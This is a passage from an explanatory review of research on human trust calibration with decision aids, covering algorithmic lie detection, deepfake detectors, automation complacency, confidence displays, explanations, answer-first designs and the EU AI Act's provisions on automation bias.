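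One group of judges had no algorithm, another always saw an algorithm's verdict, and a third could buy the verdict for £0.05. Each group judged 510 statements, 255 of them false. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that von Schenk and colleagues report.

| Who decided | Lies identified (of 255) | True statements called lies (of 255) | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges without the algorithm | 40 | 58 | 46% | −0.26 |
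| Judges who could buy its verdict | 83 | 79 | 51% | 0.04 |
| Judges who always saw its verdict | 94 | 61 | 56% | 0.37 |
| The algorithm alone | 206 | 120 | 67% | 0.94 |

Without the algorithm, judges called only 19% of the statements lies, which fits truth bias, and they were no more accurate than chance. When they saw its predictions, they identified more than twice as many lies and made hardly any more false accusations. If they had followed every prediction, they would have identified another 112 lies, but also accused another 59 people who were telling the truth.

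Among judges who always saw the algorithm's verdict, 87% agreed when it classified a statement as true, but only 40% agreed when it classified one as false. Their reluctance to accept that a statement was false protected many honest people, because the algorithm wrongly flagged 47% of the true statements, but it also led judges to believe many liars.

About a third of the judges who could buy the verdict did so, and 85% of the buyers who received a verdict of "false" made the accusation. The buyers' own suspicion alone doesn't explain this rate, because in a fourth group, where the researchers withheld the verdict from judges who asked for it, those judges did not accuse significantly more often than judges who hadn't asked.

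The buyers may account for most of the algorithm's influence. If 31% of the judges who always saw its verdict had used it as the buyers did, and the rest had ignored it, the group as a whole would have called 40% of the statements it flagged and 15% of those it cleared lies. The actual figures were 40% and 13%. If so, the groups who bought or always saw the verdict should have performed about equally well, and the gap between them in the table may be due to chance.

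Trust is one possible reason the buyers followed the algorithm's verdict so closely. Judges were more likely to ask for the verdict if they thought the algorithm was better than they were, or better than the average person, and less likely if they expected it to make many false accusations. But they gave these opinions after making their decisions, and the differences were modest. Von Schenk and colleagues also suggest that an algorithm lets people pass on responsibility for an accusation, and that paying for advice may commit people to using it.

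As with alarms for rare events, most of the algorithm's flags would be false where lies are rare. If 50 of 1,000 statements were lies, it would flag about 40 of them and about 447 of the 950 true statements. An employer who trusted it because it had beaten human judges in an experiment would therefore accuse about 11 honest people for every liar.

### Detectors for synthetic media

Deepfakes are fake images, videos and recordings made with AI. A user who trusts a deepfake detector may believe a fake that it has passed or dismiss a genuine recording that it has flagged. Whether users should follow a detector depends partly on how well they can spot fakes without it. In *Human Cognitive Processing Strategies in the Detection of AI-Generated Synthetic Media*, Liu (2026) gave 57 students brief training in the signs of manipulation, then tested them without a detector. They correctly judged 72%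 of the news items, 68% of the images and 74% of the videos.

These figures come from only four items of each type, half of them fake, so the differences between media may be due to chance. They also don't show whether the students mostly missed fakes or mostly doubted genuine material. Liu writes that detectors may not outperform people in uncertain conditions, but cites a study of human forecasters, which is weak evidence about deepfakes.

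Suppose someone who correctly judges 74% of videos uses a detector that correctly judges 85% of both fake and genuine ones (the detector's figures are invented). If she always follows it, her accuracy rises to 85%. But a forger who has the same detector can test each fake and release only those that pass, so the detector is wrong about every fake she sees. If half of the videos are fake, it is right only 42.5% of the time, and so is she if she still follows it. The detector's published accuracy would have justified her trust, but that trust would make her miss fakes she might have recognised on her own.

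## What keeps trust in line with reliability?

Someone who knows that a deepfake detector is right 85% of the time may not know which videos it gets wrong. Her trust is well calibrated in the sense that it matches the detector's average reliability, but that doesn't help her decide about a particular video. Some remedies for poor calibration improve people's knowledge of how reliable a system is on average, others improve their knowledge of when it is wrong, and some change behaviour without improving either.

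### Scoring calibration

The simplest score is the difference between how reliable people think an aid is and how reliable it really is. Skitka's students, for instance, estimated the share of events their program announced at 13 percentage points below the true figure. Trust ratings are harder to score, because nobody knows whether 5 out of 7 is too much trust for an aid that is right 90% of the time. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) address this problem with a game where a person cooperates with a robot. They put trust, reliance and the system's capability on ratio scales, which have a true zero, so that they can compare any two of the three directly.

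Weather forecasters use a stricter method that also works for advice. Before learning whether a piece of advice is right, the user states the probability that it is. The researcher subtracts the outcome (1 if the advice was right, 0 if it was wrong) from this probability, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all cases. This average is called the Brier score, and lower is better.

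In the following invented example, an aid is right in 48 of 50 easy cases and 32 of 50 hard ones, or 80% overall. On their own, three users each get 75% of the easy cases and 75% of the hard ones right. They follow the aid only where they think it is more accurate than they are.

| User | Expected accuracy of the aid, easy cases | Expected accuracy of the aid, hard cases | Brier score | Accuracy of her decisions |
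|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the same everywhere | 80% | 80% | 0.160 | 80% |
| Knows which cases are hard for the aid | 96% | 64% | 0.134 | 85.5% |
| Has the two kinds the wrong way round | 64% | 96% | 0.237 | 69.5% |

All three users believe the aid is right 80% of the time on average, so a researcher who compared only averages would call them all perfectly calibrated. But the third user would do better without the aid. Researchers on AI advice seldom make this distinction. Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies and found no formal calibration analysis of this kind in any of them.

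### Why experience often isn't enough

Good automation fails too rarely for people to learn much about its reliability by using it. An aid that fails once in 1,000 uses has an 82% chance of completing 200 uses without a failure, and one that fails once in 100 uses still has a 13% chance. An operator who has seen no failures in 200 uses therefore can't rule out that she has the less reliable aid. If she has stopped checking it, she may also have missed some failures.

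Early experience can also have too much influence on trust. In an online experiment, people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange, and their trust in an aid fell even though its reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials. In a second experiment, where the aid started at 70%, trust rose. Participants got no direct feedback on the aid's performance and the colours were almost evenly mixed, so they may simply have found it hard to notice that the aid had improved.

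In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) gave people much better conditions for learning. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then tried to pick the one they had seen from each of 40 pairs. For each pair, participants chose a picture, saw the recommendation of an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The table shows the average change in trust from one pair to the next, leaving out two combinations that rarely occurred.

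| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |

The aid's errors lowered trust nearly three times as much as its correct recommendations raised it. Even a sensible person would show this pattern, which researchers often call a negativity bias, because a reliable aid's failures are more informative than its successes. Suppose someone has seen the aid get eight out of ten recommendations right and estimates its reliability at 80%. Another success raises her estimate to 82%, while a failure lowers it to 73%, a change four times as large.

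The difference in trust between the last two rows of the table is harder to justify. In both, the participant was right at first and the aid was wrong, so she had the same evidence about its reliability. But her trust fell further if she had switched to the aid's wrong answer than if she had kept her own (p = 0.01). This is outcome bias, judging a decision or an adviser by how things turned out. *How users adjust trust in automation* describes the same pattern, in which users partly "forgive" bad advice that did no harm. When the advice was correct, the final outcome made no significant difference to trust.

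Outcome bias may not be the cause, because the participants chose when to follow the aid. If they followed it more when their trust was high, they also had more trust to lose when it was wrong. If outcome bias is the cause, it could be dangerous with safety-critical systems. Operators catch many errors before they do any damage, and those errors are their best warning of a harmful one. Fike and colleagues add that users may blame an error on a temporary outside cause, and then see little reason to rely on the system less.

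By the end of the experiment, average trust was 57 with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid. So people can learn roughly how good an aid is if it fails often and they get immediate feedback, but few operators of real automation work under such conditions. Trust still varied widely between individuals, especially with the 70% aid, where the standard deviation was 26 points.

### Training with failures and spells of manual control

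One way to prepare people for rare failures is to include some in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process-control system with a diagnostic aid. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only warned that it could make mistakes. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting the aid's advice. The training reduced complacency but didn't eliminate it. The later experiments by Manzey and colleagues had similar results, although the difference in acceptance of the final wrong diagnosis was only just statistically significant.

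This training may work without improving calibration. In a short course, an instructor has to make failures much more common than they will be in service. If a trainee sees two wrong diagnoses in 20 from an aid that fails once in 1,000 uses, and assumes that rate is typical, she will overestimate its failure rate a hundredfold. She may then check more because she distrusts the aid too much, or because she has learned what a wrong diagnosis looks like. That knowledge is more useful than the distrust, and it could last after her trust has recovered.

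Operators can also take the task back for a while. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used a flight simulation like that of the 1993 complacency experiments, with three half-hour sessions of automated engine monitoring. All the groups had detected few automation failures when, in the middle of the second session, some participants took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. Afterwards, these participants detected significantly more failures than the others.

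Ten minutes of manual work probably helps an operator because she has to look at the gauges again and remembers what normal readings are. She learns nothing from it about how often the automation fails. The manual work is easy to arrange in a simulator, but a crew would have to take it on at a quiet moment, and the benefit would presumably wear off.

### Showing how confident the system is

Neither remedy shows an operator whether a particular recommendation is right, but a display of the system's confidence in each case might. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter tested one with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw a continually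 updated indication of its confidence. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

Displaying a system's confidence helps users more when the confidence scores are well calibrated. In a recent experiment, 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI adviser. Well-calibrated confidence scores improved their accuracy by about 20%, while poorly calibrated scores improved it by only about 2% and made people more prone to automation bias.

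Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, note that high confidence ratings can raise people's trust in an AI system even when it is wrong. They argue for measuring how well a system's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. An AI system that reported 80% confidence in every answer and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its users would be in the same position as the first user in the table above.

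Even informative displays don't always help. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, people classified images of dots as mostly blue or mostly orange with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Some saw only the aid's classification, while others saw a graded signal of how strong its evidence was. The two groups did about equally well, and both fell far short of what they could have achieved by optimally combining the aid's information with their own.

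In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not their decisions. They suggest that, for decisions to improve, people also need knowledge the AI system lacks. If a doctor struggles with the same scans as an AI system, she can use a low confidence score to recognize that its diagnosis may be wrong, but not to find a better one.

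### Explaining the system's reasoning

An explanation could in principle show users where an aid will fail, but it can also raise trust without good reason, as Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*. Students in the soldier-spotting task initially considered the detector trustworthy, but distrusted it after seeing it make mistakes, even if it was reliable. Students who were told why it might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

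The explanation made errors easier to excuse but no less frequent. It could have improved the students' decisions only if they could recognise the slides it applied to, but they saw each slide for less than a second.

Newer kinds of explanation have a similar problem. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. These explanations usually give reasons for the system's answer, so they may persuade people to accept it. This can help people who trust a good system too little, but it doesn't help them decide when to overrule the system.

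### Making people answer first

A designer can require users to give their own answer before they see an aid's advice, so that they can't skip thinking about the problem. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design with 199 people, along with one that delayed the AI system's advice and one that showed it only on request. Together, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

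Answering first can also lead to disuse, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice. This may partly explain why Dzindolet and colleagues' students bet on themselves. Whether the procedure helps therefore depends on whether misuse or disuse is the bigger problem, and it does not help when an alarm leaves only seconds to respond.

### Does better calibration improve performance?

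*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) calls trust calibration a necessary condition for the most appropriate decision. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) tested whether calibration is important and found much less support for this than they had expected. Their 155 students searched X-ray images with the help of an automated screener, whose reliability went up or down in steps between 80% and 95%.

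Merritt and colleagues scored calibration in three ways: how accurately students perceived the screener's reliability at a single point in time, how closely their perceptions followed changes in that reliability, and how closely their trust followed those changes. Only the accuracy of perception was significantly related to performance and to detecting the screener's failures. Together, the three scores accounted for just 9% of the variation in performance and 4% in failure detection.

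These figures are low but not negligible. Nine per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.30, twice the average that Patton found between trust and dependence. Calibration also couldn't make much difference in this experiment. If a student was right 70% of the time on her own, a screener that was at least 80% reliable was better than she was. If she thought a 95% reliable screener was only 85% reliable, she still had reason to follow it. Misjudging an aid's average reliability leads to the wrong choice only when it makes a person wrong about whether she or the aid is more reliable. So exact calibration can't be necessary for good decisions, contrary to what *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* claims.

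All three scores also concerned the screener's overall reliability and didn't measure whether students knew which images it would get wrong. In the invented example above, three users with the same belief about average reliability made correct decisions between 69.5% and 85.5% of the time. Merritt and colleagues' results are therefore a good reason to doubt the value of teaching people an aid's average reliability, but a weaker reason to doubt the value of knowing which cases it gets wrong. A fairer test of both would use an aid that is sometimes worse than its users and ask them how likely each recommendation is to be right.

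### Changing the work instead

People also fail to check because they don't have time. Changing their trust may then be the wrong remedy, as the pump example shows. The well-informed operator looked every ten minutes, at a total cost of 0.20 units per minute. Suppose her manager wants her to look every five minutes. He could move the gauge into her office, which would cut the cost of a look from 1 unit to 0.25 and halve her total cost to 0.10. Or he could persuade her that the pump fails four times as often as it really does. She would then also look every five minutes, but her total cost would rise to 0.25, because her original trust was accurate.

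Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. How often they followed wrong advice depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to understand, and how much they were paid. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze unaided. Explanations may fail in so many other experiments because reading them is often as much work as doing the task.

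The 1993 experiments and Daly's air-defence task suggest that workload matters too. None of these experiments compared a change in workload or in the effort of checking with an attempt to change trust that took the same resources, so they don't prove that changing the work is more effective. But where people already have a fair idea of how reliable a system is, correcting their trust can achieve little more, while making checks easier can still help. An easy check must also use evidence independent of the system, which the hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* did not.

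European law puts more emphasis on awareness. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias, defined as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended). Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Under the 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. *Automation bias in the AI Act*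 argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Skitka's experiment supports this objection, because her students followed many of the program's wrong instructions even though they knew it made mistakes.
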